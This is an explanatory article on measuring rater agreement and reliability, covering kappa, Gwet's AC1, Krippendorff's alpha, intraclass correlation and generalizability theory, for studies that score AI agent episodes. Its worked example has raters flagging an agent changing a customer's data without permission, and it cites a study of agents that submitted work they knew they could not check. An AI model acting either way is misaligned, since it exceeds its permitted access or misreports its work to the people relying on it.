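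Developers training an agent for a varied public have more reason to keep the individual scores. Jafari and colleagues suggest that raters state their approach before they begin, so developers can see which view each score represents. For safety reviews, they recommend that people look more closely at responses on which raters strongly disagree. If three reviewers give a response 5, 5 and 1 for safety, the average of 3.7 looks acceptable, but the reviewer who gave the 1 may have noticed a danger the other two missed.

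## Measuring how far raters agree

Researchers need to know both why raters disagree and how much. An agreement coefficient expresses the amount as a single number. Several coefficients are in common use, and the same ratings can look mediocre on one and nearly perfect on another, especially when the behaviour under study is rare.

Suppose that two raters, A and B, check 100 episodes for a safety violation, such as an agent changing a customer's data without permission.

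| | B flags | B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A clears | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of episodes on which the raters give the same answer, here (5 + 85) / 100 = 0.90. It is easy to understand, and every study should report it, but some of it is due to chance. If A and B had each flagged ten episodes at random, they would on average have both flagged one episode and both cleared 81, for a raw agreement of 0.82.

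With more than two raters, the usual method is to average the agreement over all pairs of raters. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* instead compared each verdict with the majority verdict on the same episode, counting ties as failures. Raters judged both players in recordings of humans, where one player gives an instruction and the other carries it out. Their verdicts matched the majority 87.56% of the time for one role and 91.88% for the other, but the main text and the appendix assign these figures to opposite roles.

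Both figures overstate how far the raters agree, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. When three raters split two to one, two of them still match the majority, so three people tossing coins would match it 75% of the time. If each episode had two or three raters, 87.56% means that any two of them agreed only about 75% of the time, and 91.88% means about 84%. Comparing each rater with the majority of the others would avoid this problem.

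The same study includes an agent that could not see and carried out its instructions in only about 2% of episodes. Raters' verdicts on it matched the majority 98.22% of the time, but marking every episode a failure without watching would have matched about as often. Balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight, was 84.33%. Together, these figures imply that when the majority passed an episode, only about 70% of the individual verdicts were passes. With three raters per episode, that share cannot fall below 67%, since a majority needs two of the three votes.

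### Correcting for chance

The kappa coefficients and Gwet's AC1 all have the same form:

**coefficient = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)**

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The coefficients differ in how they estimate chance.

*Cohen's kappa* is for two raters who both score every episode. It calculates *p*ₑ by multiplying the two raters' rates of using each category and adding up the products. A and B each flag 10% of episodes and clear 90%, so *p*ₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

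*Fleiss's kappa* is for three or more raters. Every episode needs the same number of ratings, but they can come from different people. For each episode, the analyst finds the share of pairs of raters who agree. If two raters pass an episode and one fails it, one of the three pairs agrees, so the share is 1/3. In symbols, if *K* people rate the episode and *m* of them choose a given category, the share is

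*P*ᵢ = Σ *m*(*m* − 1) / [*K*(*K* − 1)]

with the sum running over the categories. The average of these shares is *p*ₒ. To estimate chance, the analyst pools all the ratings, finds the proportion in each category, and adds up the squares of the proportions.

With two raters, Fleiss's kappa is the same as an older coefficient, Scott's pi. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* discusses Scott's pi alongside Cohen's kappa. Pi and Cohen's kappa are equal when both raters flag equally often, as they do here. If one rater is more severe, Cohen's kappa is slightly higher because its estimate of chance agreement accounts for the difference. For example, if A flags 20 episodes and B flags five of those 20 and no others, Cohen's kappa is 0.35 and Scott's pi is 0.31.

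*Randolph's free-marginal kappa* works for any number of raters and sets *p*ₑ at 1/*q*, where *q* is the number of categories. It suits studies in which raters can use each category as often as they like, and the SOTOPIA study used it for its binned scores. In the example, *p*ₑ is 0.5 and the coefficient is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. One weakness is that unused categories raise the coefficient. If the form had also offered "unclear" and nobody had chosen it, the same ratings would give 0.85.

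*Gwet's AC1* was designed for data in which one category dominates. Its estimate of chance is

*p*ₑ = Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / (*q* − 1)

where *p* is the pooled share of ratings in a category. With two categories this comes to 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.88. The idea behind the formula is that raters guess only on hard episodes. When nearly all the ratings fall in one category, the formula treats most episodes as easy, so it attributes little of the agreement to guessing.

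*Weighted kappa* is for two raters and ordered categories. It counts close scores as a smaller disagreement than distant ones by giving each pair a penalty, usually the distance between the two scores or its square:

κ = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The expected penalty comes from pairing every score by one rater with every score by the other. Squaring the difference between scores makes large disagreements count for much more, so a study should report which penalty it used. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes AC2, a version of AC1 with similar weights.

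| Coefficient | Suited to | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any study, alongside another coefficient | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two raters throughout, unordered categories | 0.44 |
| Weighted kappa | The same two raters throughout, ordered categories | 0.44 |
| Fleiss's kappa | Several raters, equal numbers of ratings per episode | 0.44 |
| Free-marginal kappa | Any number of raters, no expected share for each category | 0.80 |
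| Gwet's AC1 | Any number of raters, one dominant category | 0.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, any scale, missing scores | 0.45 |

Raw agreement alone does not show how much of the agreement could be due to chance. In *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labelled 216 records of agents using software tools as safe, unsafe or a technical failure. They agreed on 210 (97.22%), but the paper reports neither a chance-corrected coefficient nor how often each label occurred.

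The paper's other results allow a rough estimate of kappa. The records came in equal numbers from three agents, which the automated judge had found safe in about 79%, 15% and 6% of cases on average. If the sample was typical, about a third of the records were safe and kappa would be around 0.94, which suggests that the agreement was not just chance. If only 5% of the records had been safe, the same six disagreements would have given a kappa of about 0.71.

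The annotators also had advantages that other raters may lack. Both belonged to the research project and had a background in agent safety, and each record came with its own written safety criterion. Chen and colleagues left out the six disputed records when they checked the automated judge, so they tested it only on cases on which the annotators agreed.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead of agreement:

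**α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ**

*D*ₒ is the average difference between scores given to the same episode, and *D*ₑ is the average difference across all pairs of scores in the study. Alpha is 1 if raters never differ, and 0 if two scores for the same episode differ, on average, as much as two scores drawn at random.

Alpha can be calculated even when some scores are missing, because *D*ₒ uses whatever pairs of scores each episode has. This makes it convenient for crowdworker studies, in which few people score every episode. *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022) gives a formula in which episodes with more scores get more weight and an episode with only one score is excluded.

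The analyst chooses how to measure the difference between two scores, and this choice, the distance function, fits alpha to the scale:

- For unordered categories, the distance is 0 if the scores match and 1 if they don't. *Rating Roulette* (2025) notes that alpha then becomes a chance-corrected share of exact matches, much like kappa.
- For ordered categories, the distance depends on how many of the study's scores lie between the two. The analyst counts all the scores from one category to the other, including only half of those in the two end categories, and squares the result.
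- For numeric scales with equal steps, the distance is the squared difference, so 1 and 5 are 16 apart while 4 and 5 are only 1 apart.

Suppose two raters score four episodes from 1 to 5 in each of two studies. Their pairs of scores are (1, 2), (3, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 5) in the first study, and (1, 5), (3, 3), (4, 2) and (5, 5) in the second. Both studies contain the same eight scores and two exact matches, but the disagreements are much larger in the second.

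| | Unordered | Ordered | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow disagreements | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Wide disagreements | 0.42 | 0.00 | −0.09 |

With equal steps, the squared differences in the narrow case are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so *D*ₒ is 0.5. The average squared difference between any two of the eight scores is 4.57, so alpha is 1 − 0.5 / 4.57 = 0.89. In the wide case *D*ₒ is 5, slightly more than expected by chance, so alpha is negative. *The emotions that we perceive in music* (2019) lists small samples and systematic disagreement as causes of negative values.

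A study should name its distance function, because readers can't interpret alpha without it. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) built AI characters that decide when an emergency justifies breaking a traffic rule. Thirty people each rated eight excerpts from the characters' records on a seven-point agreement scale. In describing this evaluation, the paper reports an alpha of 0.71 but gives no distance function or confidence interval.

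The mix of excerpts also makes this figure hard to interpret. A quarter came from a simpler baseline agent, which averaged 3.42, compared with 5.78 for PAVE. That gap increases the differences between scores drawn at random, which raises alpha. If evaluators could not tell one PAVE excerpt from another, and their ratings of each agent varied around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.65, an equal-steps alpha would still be about 0.71. The evaluators may therefore have agreed only that PAVE was better than the baseline. That may be enough for comparing the two agents, but Yehia and colleagues also compare scores for separate parts of PAVE, for which they would need to calculate alpha on the PAVE excerpts alone.

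### Why the coefficients differ for rare behaviour

If violations are common, the choice of coefficient matters much less. Suppose A and B both flag 45 of the 100 episodes, each flags five more that the other clears, and both clear the remaining 45. They still disagree on ten episodes, so raw agreement is 0.90 as before, but Cohen's kappa, free-marginal kappa and AC1 are now all 0.80, because chance agreement is 0.5 for all three when the two categories are equally common.

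As violations become rarer, the three estimates of chance agreement diverge. In the original example, Cohen's formula gives 0.82, because two raters who rarely report violations will usually agree by chance. The estimate stays at 0.5 with free-marginal kappa and falls to 0.18 with AC1.

Statisticians have criticised kappa for this behaviour. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it highly contradictory for kappa to be low when raters nearly always agree about a rare disease. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a coefficient such as AC1 when one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases.

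However, a low kappa can accurately describe the ratings. Suppose each rater correctly labels 90% of violations and 90% of harmless episodes, and the raters' errors are independent.

| Episodes with a violation | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Share of a rater's flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 90% |
| 40% | 0.82 | 0.63 | 86% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.39 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.07 | 8% |

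The raters are equally accurate in every row, but when only 1% of episodes contain a violation, 11 out of 12 flags are false alarms, and a team that relied on them would waste most of its time. The low kappa reflects this, while raw agreement does not change. The table also gives little support to the 60% rule, because kappa has fallen by only 0.01 when 60% of episodes are harmless.

AC1 can be high even when raters have detected nothing. If A and B each flag ten of 100 episodes at random, on average they will both flag one, each flag nine that the other clears, and both clear 81. Cohen's kappa is then 0, free-marginal kappa is 0.64 and AC1 is 0.78. An AC1 of 0.88 for a rare violation is only a little higher than random flagging at the same rate would give. The assumption behind AC1 is reasonable when the common cases are obvious, but raters may clear a long transcript because they missed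 the one line that mattered.

Kappa values cannot be compared between studies with different rates of violation. If a team moves from a test set in which half the episodes contain violations to ordinary use, where few do, kappa will fall even if the raters are just as careful.

### What to report for rare behaviour

The table of counts is the most useful thing to report, because readers can calculate any coefficient from it. In the example, the table shows that the raters agreed on only 5 of the 15 episodes that either of them flagged.

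*Positive agreement* expresses this as a rate. If both raters flag *a* episodes, and one rater alone flags *b* and the other *c*, it is

2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

which here is 10 / 20 = 0.50. When one rater flags an episode, the other has flagged it half the time. The equivalent figure for clearances is 170 / 180 = 0.94. For random flagging at the same rate, positive agreement would be 0.10, so A and B were clearly detecting something.

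When a study has several categories, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends checking each category's contribution to kappa, because the overall value can hide poor agreement on one of them. This check does not help with only two categories, since Fleiss's kappa is then the same for both, but positive agreement still distinguishes them.

The counts also give a rough estimate of how many violations both raters missed. Suppose a third person reviews the 15 flagged episodes and confirms that all contain violations. Each rater caught five of the ten violations the other caught, which suggests that each catches about half of all violations. If their misses are independent, there are about 20 violations in total, and both raters missed about five. The true number would be higher if some violations are hard for everyone to see. If the third person instead rejects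 the ten disputed flags, half of each rater's flags were false alarms, and the instructions may be too broad.

A team can better estimate how often raters miss violations by adding episodes known to contain them, but kappa will be higher on this enriched set than on ordinary episodes. The report should state how the team chose the episodes.

### Confidence intervals and small samples

An agreement coefficient is an estimate from a sample of episodes. For the 100 episodes in the example, Cohen's kappa is 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.73 by the standard large-sample formula. In the balanced version, with the same number of episodes and the same raw agreement, kappa is 0.80 and the interval is much narrower, at 0.68 to 0.92. When violations are rare, kappa depends mostly on the few episodes that at least one rater flagged. If B had cleared one of the five episodes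 that both raters flagged, raw agreement would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.89, but kappa would have fallen from 0.44 to 0.36.

Bootstrapping gives a confidence interval for any coefficient. The analyst draws 100 episodes at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the coefficient. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The ratings of an episode must stay together because they are not independent. *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) describes software that does this for alpha. Bootstrapping works poorly if the sample contains only two or three violations, because the repeated samples can only reuse those few.

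These intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of episodes but not from the choice of raters. A study with only two raters can't show how well a different pair would have agreed, no matter how many episodes they score.

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of labels for what agents do, with 10 actions such as planning, 46 sub-actions and 120 narrower "leaf" categories. Two of the researchers applied the labels to 15 sentences about agents from research papers, and their kappa was 0.53 for actions and 0.48 for sub-actions. They then discussed the unclear definitions for an hour and a half and rewrote them. On 20 new sentences, their kappa was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions.

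Clearer definitions probably helped. A kappa of 0.87 implies that the two researchers chose the same action for 18 of the 20 sentences, but that is a very small sample, so the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.96.

Gao and colleagues later tested human agreement on quotes from agents' own records, which is closer to how people will use the labels.

| Level | Number of labels | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | 95% interval |
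|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 10 | 0.859 | 0.814 | 0.70 to 0.91 |
| Sub-action | 46 | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.32 to 0.56 |
| Leaf | 120 | 0.297 | 0.268 | 0.16 to 0.38 |

The paper reports 90 quotes, but none of the three raw agreement figures is possible with 90. All three are possible with 64 quotes (55, 31 and 19 matches), so the analysis may have left some out.

People can apply the ten actions fairly consistently, but they choose the same leaf label less than a third of the time. Little of that agreement is due to chance, because two people rarely pick the same one of 120 labels by luck. The low agreement matters because one of the paper's more striking findings depends on leaf labels. Its automated tool identified 4 of 16 failed attempts and 1 of 16 successful ones in which the agent recognised it could not check its work and submitted it anyway. Another annotator might have produced quite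 different counts. Gao and colleagues say that fine-grained uses of the labels need more validation.

When two raters choose neighbouring leaves under the same action, Cohen's kappa also counts this as complete disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha could give partial credit with a distance function that is small when only the leaf differs and large when the action differs. Hughes's software accepts custom distance functions.

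### Cut-offs

Many papers interpret their coefficient with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted their divisions were arbitrary but thought them a useful guideline. Krippendorff sets a stricter standard, recommending that researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8. He and his colleagues adopted these limits in the late 1960s for a study of violence on television. An alpha of 0.71, as in the PAVE study, is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but supports only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's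 standard.

The label can also depend on the choice of coefficient. In the safety example, the same ratings are "moderate" on Cohen's kappa, "substantial" on free-marginal kappa and "almost perfect" on AC1. In real data from *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, which fall into different bands. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the Landis and Koch labels for AC1. Researchers should choose the coefficient before they see the results, so that they aren't tempted to pick the one with the best label.

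Sampling error can also make the labels uncertain. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the kappa of 0.814 for actions is just inside "almost perfect", but its interval extends well into "substantial". In the safety example, the interval around 0.44 runs from "slight" to "substantial".

Whether a study is good enough depends on what the scores are for, even when the coefficient is exact. The SOTOPIA crowdworkers agreed poorly on believability, yet their average scores separated the agents. A safety team that needs to catch every violation could have an alpha above 0.8 and still miss too many. Krippendorff ties the required level of agreement to how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be, and they are much more serious when deciding whether to release an agent than when choosing between two early prototypes.

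## How reliable an averaged score is

The coefficients in the previous section describe how closely individual raters agree, but most studies report averages over several raters. An average can be reliable even when individuals agree poorly. Each score combines the quality of the episode, which is the same for every rater, with the rater's own severity and errors, which partly cancel in an average.

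Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested how reliable averaged scores are by running the same rating study twice. In each run, crowdworkers judged how similar two words were in meaning, and each of 353 word pairs received 13 ratings. Comparing one rating per pair from each run gave a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.574. Comparing the averages of all 13 ratings raised alpha to 0.940, which means the second crowd produced almost the same averages as the first even though the individual ratings were no less noisy.

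### Variance components in a pilot

A small pilot can show how many raters a study needs. Suppose that five raters each score the same 30 episodes from 0 to 10. The episode effects, rater effects and remainders in the first section's model each have a variance. Each of these is a *variance component*, the part of the total variation that comes from one source. In this pilot they are:

| Source | Symbol | Variance | Standard deviation |
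|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | *A* | 4 | 2.0 |
| Raters | *B* | 1 | 1.0 |
| Remainder | *E* | 3 | 1.7 |

These components can be calculated from three *mean squares*, which statistical software reports in a standard analysis of variance. The mean square for episodes estimates 5*A* + *E*, because there are five raters. The mean square for raters estimates 30*B* + *E*, because there are 30 episodes, and the mean square for the remainder estimates *E* alone. The three values here are 23, 33 and 3, so *E* is 3, *A* is (23 − 3) / 5 = 4 and *B* is (33 − 3) / 30 = 1. Subtracting *E* removes the part of each mean square that error would produce even if all the episodes were equally good and all the raters equally severe.

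With these components, two people who score the same episode will differ by about 2.3 points on average. The averages of two separate panels of five will differ by about 1 point.

### The forms of the intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the variance between episodes divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. Shrout and Fleiss define it as the correlation between two measurements of the episodes made in the same way, where a measurement can be one rater's scores or a panel's average. An ICC of 0.83 for a panel of five therefore means that the averages of two such panels would correlate at about 0.83.

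The forms differ in whether rater severity counts as error and in how many ratings go into each score.

| | One rater | Mean of *K* raters | Pilot, one rater | Pilot, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement | *A* / (*A* + *B* + *E*) | *A* / [*A* + (*B* + *E*)/*K*] | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Consistency | *A* / (*A* + *E*) | *A* / (*A* + *E*/*K*) | 0.57 | 0.87 |

Shrout and Fleiss label each form of the ICC with two numbers. The first is 1 if different people score each episode, 2 if the same sample of raters scores every episode, and 3 if the raters who score every episode are the only ones of interest. The second is the number of ratings averaged in each score. ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement for a single rater, and ICC(2,5) measures it for the mean of five. ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,5) are the corresponding measures of consistency.

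Much statistical software uses a later system with ten forms of the intraclass correlation. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* finds that four of these have no equivalent in Shrout and Fleiss's paper. Describing the form in words avoids confusion between the two systems.

The choice of ICC form can change the result greatly. Shrout and Fleiss calculate all six of their forms for a small table of four judges rating six targets. The judges rank the targets similarly but differ greatly in severity. Consistency is 0.71 for a single judge and 0.91 for the mean of four, but absolute agreement for a single judge is only 0.29. If the analyst wrongly treats the data as though different people had rated each target, the single-judge figure falls to 0.17. A paper that reports only "ICC = 0.91" could therefore be describing judges whose individual scores don't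 reliably show whether a target meets a fixed standard.

### Choosing a form

Researchers should use the ICC for the number of ratings that go into each score they analyse. If five people score every episode and the researchers analyse the averages, the five-rater figure applies. If five people score the pilot but only one will score each episode in the main study, the single-rater figure of 0.50 applies, even though the pilot's averages reached 0.83.

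A pass mark requires absolute agreement, while consistency is enough for comparing agents if the same raters score all of them. But in many studies each rater scores only some of the episodes, and different episodes share only some raters, so differences in rater severity only partly cancel when agents are compared. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark object that earlier guidelines ignored such incomplete designs, which led researchers to analyse them as if every rater had scored everything or as if no two episodes had shared a rater. Researchers can still estimate the variance components with a mixed model, which tolerates missing scores, and use the record of who rated what to work out how much of the severity remains.

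Researchers must also decide whether their raters are a sample of possible raters or the only ones of interest. Shrout and Fleiss's numbering links this choice to the choice between agreement and consistency, but ten Hove and colleagues treat the two as separate, so a study can estimate consistency among raters drawn from a larger group. They also argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat their raters as the only ones of interest.

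Treating a panel as fixed counts some of its disagreement as part of what the study measures. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* gives an example with simulated scores from three language models, each using four versions of the instructions. The reliability of the average is 0.93 if the models represent language models in general, and 0.98 if these three are the only ones of interest. The higher figure is valid, but it supports a narrower claim about the scores this panel gives. That might be all a company with a permanent review board needs, but readers of a study that hires crowdworkers almost always want to know whether other people would give similar scores.

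Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, instead recommend calculating all the single-score forms and comparing them. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, the raters differ in severity, and the study should report both figures. This is good practice when every rater scores every episode, since it requires no extra ratings and reveals the difference in severity directly. The comparison doesn't show which figure a decision depends on, so researchers should still choose their main form in advance.

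### The Spearman–Brown formula

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of one rating. It follows from the pilot's numbers. For absolute agreement, the episode variance is 4 and the error variance is 1 + 3 = 4, so one rating has a reliability of 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.50. Averaging five ratings leaves the episode variance at 4 but divides the error variance by five:

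4 / (4 + 4/5) = (5 × 4) / (5 × 4 + 4) = 20 / 24 = 0.83

Dividing the top and bottom of the middle fraction by the total variance of 8 turns 4/8 into the single-rating reliability, 0.50, wherever it appears:

(5 × 0.50) / (5 × 0.50 + 0.50) = 2.5 / 3 = 0.83

The last 0.50 in the denominator is the share of variance due to error, or 1 − ρ₁, where ρ₁ is the reliability of one rating. For any number of ratings *K*, the reliability of the average is therefore

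**ρ_K = *K*ρ₁ / [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ₁]**

Starting from the single-rater consistency of 0.57 gives 0.87 for five raters, as in the table above. Rearranging the formula gives the number of ratings needed to reach a target reliability ρ*:

*K* = ρ*(1 − ρ₁) / [ρ₁(1 − ρ*)]

Based on the pilot, an absolute agreement of 0.90 would require 0.90 × 0.50 / (0.50 × 0.10) = 9 raters, while a consistency of 0.90 would require only seven. Each additional rater helps less than the one before. Going from one rater to five raises absolute agreement from 0.50 to 0.83, but adding four more raises it by only 0.07.

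Wong and Paritosh checked the formula against their repeated study. They estimated the reliability of a single rating from only two ratings per word pair, and the formula's predictions closely matched the results for averages of up to 13 ratings. However, their estimate drew on 353 word pairs, and the raters varied from pair to pair, so it reflected many people's ratings.

The pilot's estimate of rater variance, 1, comes from only five people, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 0.3 to 9. Reaching an absolute agreement of 0.90 takes eight raters if the true variance is 0.3 and 27 if it is 9. Adding episodes to the pilot would hardly narrow this interval, because a better estimate of how much raters differ requires more raters. Shrout and Fleiss recommend choosing the number of raters from the lower confidence limit of the pilot's ICC instead of from the estimate itself.

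The formula assumes that new raters resemble the old ones and that their errors are independent. If all the raters share an error, the ICC counts it as a real difference between episodes. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* simulates language-model raters that share a bias towards longer answers. The variance attributed to the answers was 1.09, compared with 0.87 when simulated human raters scored them, partly because the models scored longer answers higher. The models' average score still had a reliability of 0.93.

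The formula also applies only to averages. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for studies that decide each episode by majority vote. For those studies, they suggest collecting the ratings twice and comparing the two sets of verdicts, or simulating a second collection by resampling the existing ratings.

### Reading a published ICC

Papers often report only the ICC for the average, which depends on how many raters took part. Rearranged, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the figure for one rater:

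ρ₁ = ρ_K / [*K* − (*K* − 1)ρ_K]

*One Sentence, One Drama* (Shi, Yan et al., 2026) presents a system of AI agents that turns a one-sentence idea into a short video drama. Twenty people rated dramas that this system and seven others made from the same 50 ideas, and the ICC(2,20) ranged from 0.79 to 0.86 across the eight systems. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from a small language model on a scale of 0 to 100, and their average scores had an ICC of 0.996.

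The table adds two studies with fewer raters. In *CLIN* (2026), five people rated the creativity of short Persian literary texts. In *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (2026), three people rated the rapport between people and a robot.

| Study | Raters | Reported ICC of the average | Implied ICC of one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari | 9 | 0.996 | 0.97 |
| *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* | 3 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
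| Shi and colleagues | 20 | 0.79 to 0.86 | 0.16 to 0.23 |
| *CLIN* | 5 | 0.40 to 0.56 | 0.12 to 0.20 |

The rapport and drama studies report similar reliability for their averaged scores, but a single rapport rater is about as reliable as six to ten drama raters together. In the drama study, Shi and colleagues made up for weak agreement between individual raters by recruiting many of them. A team using the same method with five raters should expect a reliability of about 0.48 to 0.61.

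*CLIN* shows that averaging a few ratings is not always enough. Given how much its individual raters agreed, an average would need between 16 and 31 raters to reach a reliability of 0.80, depending on the quality being judged.

In Tiwari's study, by contrast, averaging nine people's scores added very little reliability. The average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967, which matches the implied ICC for one rater. Such close agreement on a 0–100 scale is unusual. In the earlier study of grading scales, twelve graduate students using a scale of the same length had a single-rater ICC of about 0.63. The answers in Tiwari's study may have differed so much in quality that they were easy to score, or the raters may have shared a strict way of scoring. We can't tell which from the ICC alone.

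The number of ratings can also vary within a study. For *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026), annotators rated texts for their use of evidence and intuition. The ICCs were 0.14 and 0.16 for one rater, and 0.62 and 0.65 for the average of ten ratings. But 1,000 of the study's 1,300 texts had only five ratings, and for an average of five the formula gives about 0.45 and 0.48.

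Conventional labels make it easier to overlook such differences. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* repeats a common guideline under which an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good and above 0.9 is excellent. The drama ratings are "good" as averages and "poor" individually. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether averages should meet the same standards as single ratings, and they urge researchers to report both figures. The single-rater figure describes how well the rating process works, and the averaged figure describes the data that people will use. Under the guideline, researchers should also report the form of the ICC and a confidence interval.

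Reporting the reliability of both a single rating and the average also prevents a mistake that Shrout and Fleiss describe. A researcher had 30 observers rate how warm people seemed and correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the average rating. She then drew conclusions about how a single observer perceives warmth, although the reliability of one observer's rating was below 0.30.

### Episodes of similar quality

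The next table shows how far reliability falls when episodes are more alike. It keeps the pilot's rater variance of 1 and remainder of 3, and changes only the variance between episodes.

| Variance between episodes | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of five | Standard error of a mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.89 |

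The last column shows the typical error in an episode's average score, which is the square root of (*B* + *E*)/*K*. It is the same in every row because the raters have not changed. An average of 6.0 from five raters has a 95% confidence interval of about 4.3 to 7.7, whether the ICC is 0.95 or 0.24.

A team may meet this problem as its agents improve. Early versions produce a mixture of good and terrible episodes, which raters can easily tell apart. Later versions produce mostly decent ones, and the ICC drops. The team might conclude that its raters have become careless and retrain them, when the remaining differences are too small for five people to measure. Adding a few disastrous episodes to a test set raises the ICC, even though the raters' judgment has not improved.

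The drama study shows this effect in real ratings. Shi and colleagues calculated the ICC separately for each system, so it measures how well raters distinguished between dramas from the same system. Those dramas were fairly similar in quality, while the differences between systems were much larger, with average scores from 1.67 to 3.52 on a five-point scale. If the standard deviations in the paper describe single ratings, calculating one ICC across all eight systems' dramas would raise the ICC for one rater from around 0.2 to roughly 0.5, using the same ratings.

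Researchers should therefore report the standard error alongside the ICC and describe how they chose the episodes. The standard error is in points on the scale, so a reader can judge whether it is small enough for the decision at hand.

### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory* extends the same arithmetic to studies with more than one source of error, such as raters, tasks and repeated attempts. A *generalizability study*, usually a pilot, estimates the variance component for each source. A *decision study* then uses these components to predict how reliable other designs would be, before anyone collects more ratings. The prediction of nine raters from the pilot was a simple decision study.

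With more sources of variation, a decision study can show where extra ratings help most. In the simulated example from *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, one score from one language model with one version of the instructions has a reliability of 0.74. Asking the same model five times with the same instructions and averaging the scores raises this only to 0.78. Averaging four scores, from two models with two versions of the instructions each, raises it to 0.88. Repeated requests average out the model's random variation, but not its particular preferences. Asking one person to score an episode five times would likewise reduce the effect of carelessness, but not the effect of that rater's severity or opinions.

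Researchers first have to decide what they are measuring. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), 30 students each wrote four texts for a Chinese exam, and two people and seven AI models scored them. The researchers wanted to measure the students, not the individual texts, so differences between a student's texts were a source of error, just like differences between raters. Even if a panel graded each text almost perfectly, the scores could still misrepresent the ability of a student who happened to get an easy topic.

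An agent is to its episodes as a student is to their texts. Suppose that several agents attempt the same tasks once each, and that the pilot's episode variance of 4 has three parts. Differences between the agents' general abilities account for 0.4, and differences in the difficulty of the tasks account for 2. The other 1.6 comes from agents being better at some tasks than others and from luck in a single attempt. If the same raters score every agent, their severity cancels from the comparison, as does the difficulty of the tasks. The reliability of the agents' average scores is then

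0.4 / [0.4 + 1.6/*N* + 3/(*N* × *K*)]

where *N* is the number of tasks and *K* the number of ratings per episode. Two designs with 100 ratings per agent give opposite results:

| Design | Reliability for episodes | Reliability for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks, 20 raters | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 50 tasks, 2 raters | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The first design measures each episode very well, but five tasks are too few to show which agent is better in general, and another five could easily change the ranking. More raters would not help much, because even with perfect scores for every episode, the reliability for agents would only reach 0.56. The second design measures individual episodes poorly but is much better at ranking agents.

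The formula assumes that no rater favours a particular agent, for instance because of its writing style. The fuller version in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* includes a term for such preferences, divided by the number of raters. If these preferences account for 0.1 of the pilot's remainder of 3, the second design's reliability for agents falls from 0.87 to 0.78, because two raters are too few to average them out. The first design's reliability hardly changes. The same paper calls the large interaction between people and tasks the most important empirical result for tests in which people perform a task, because it means a dependable score requires many tasks.

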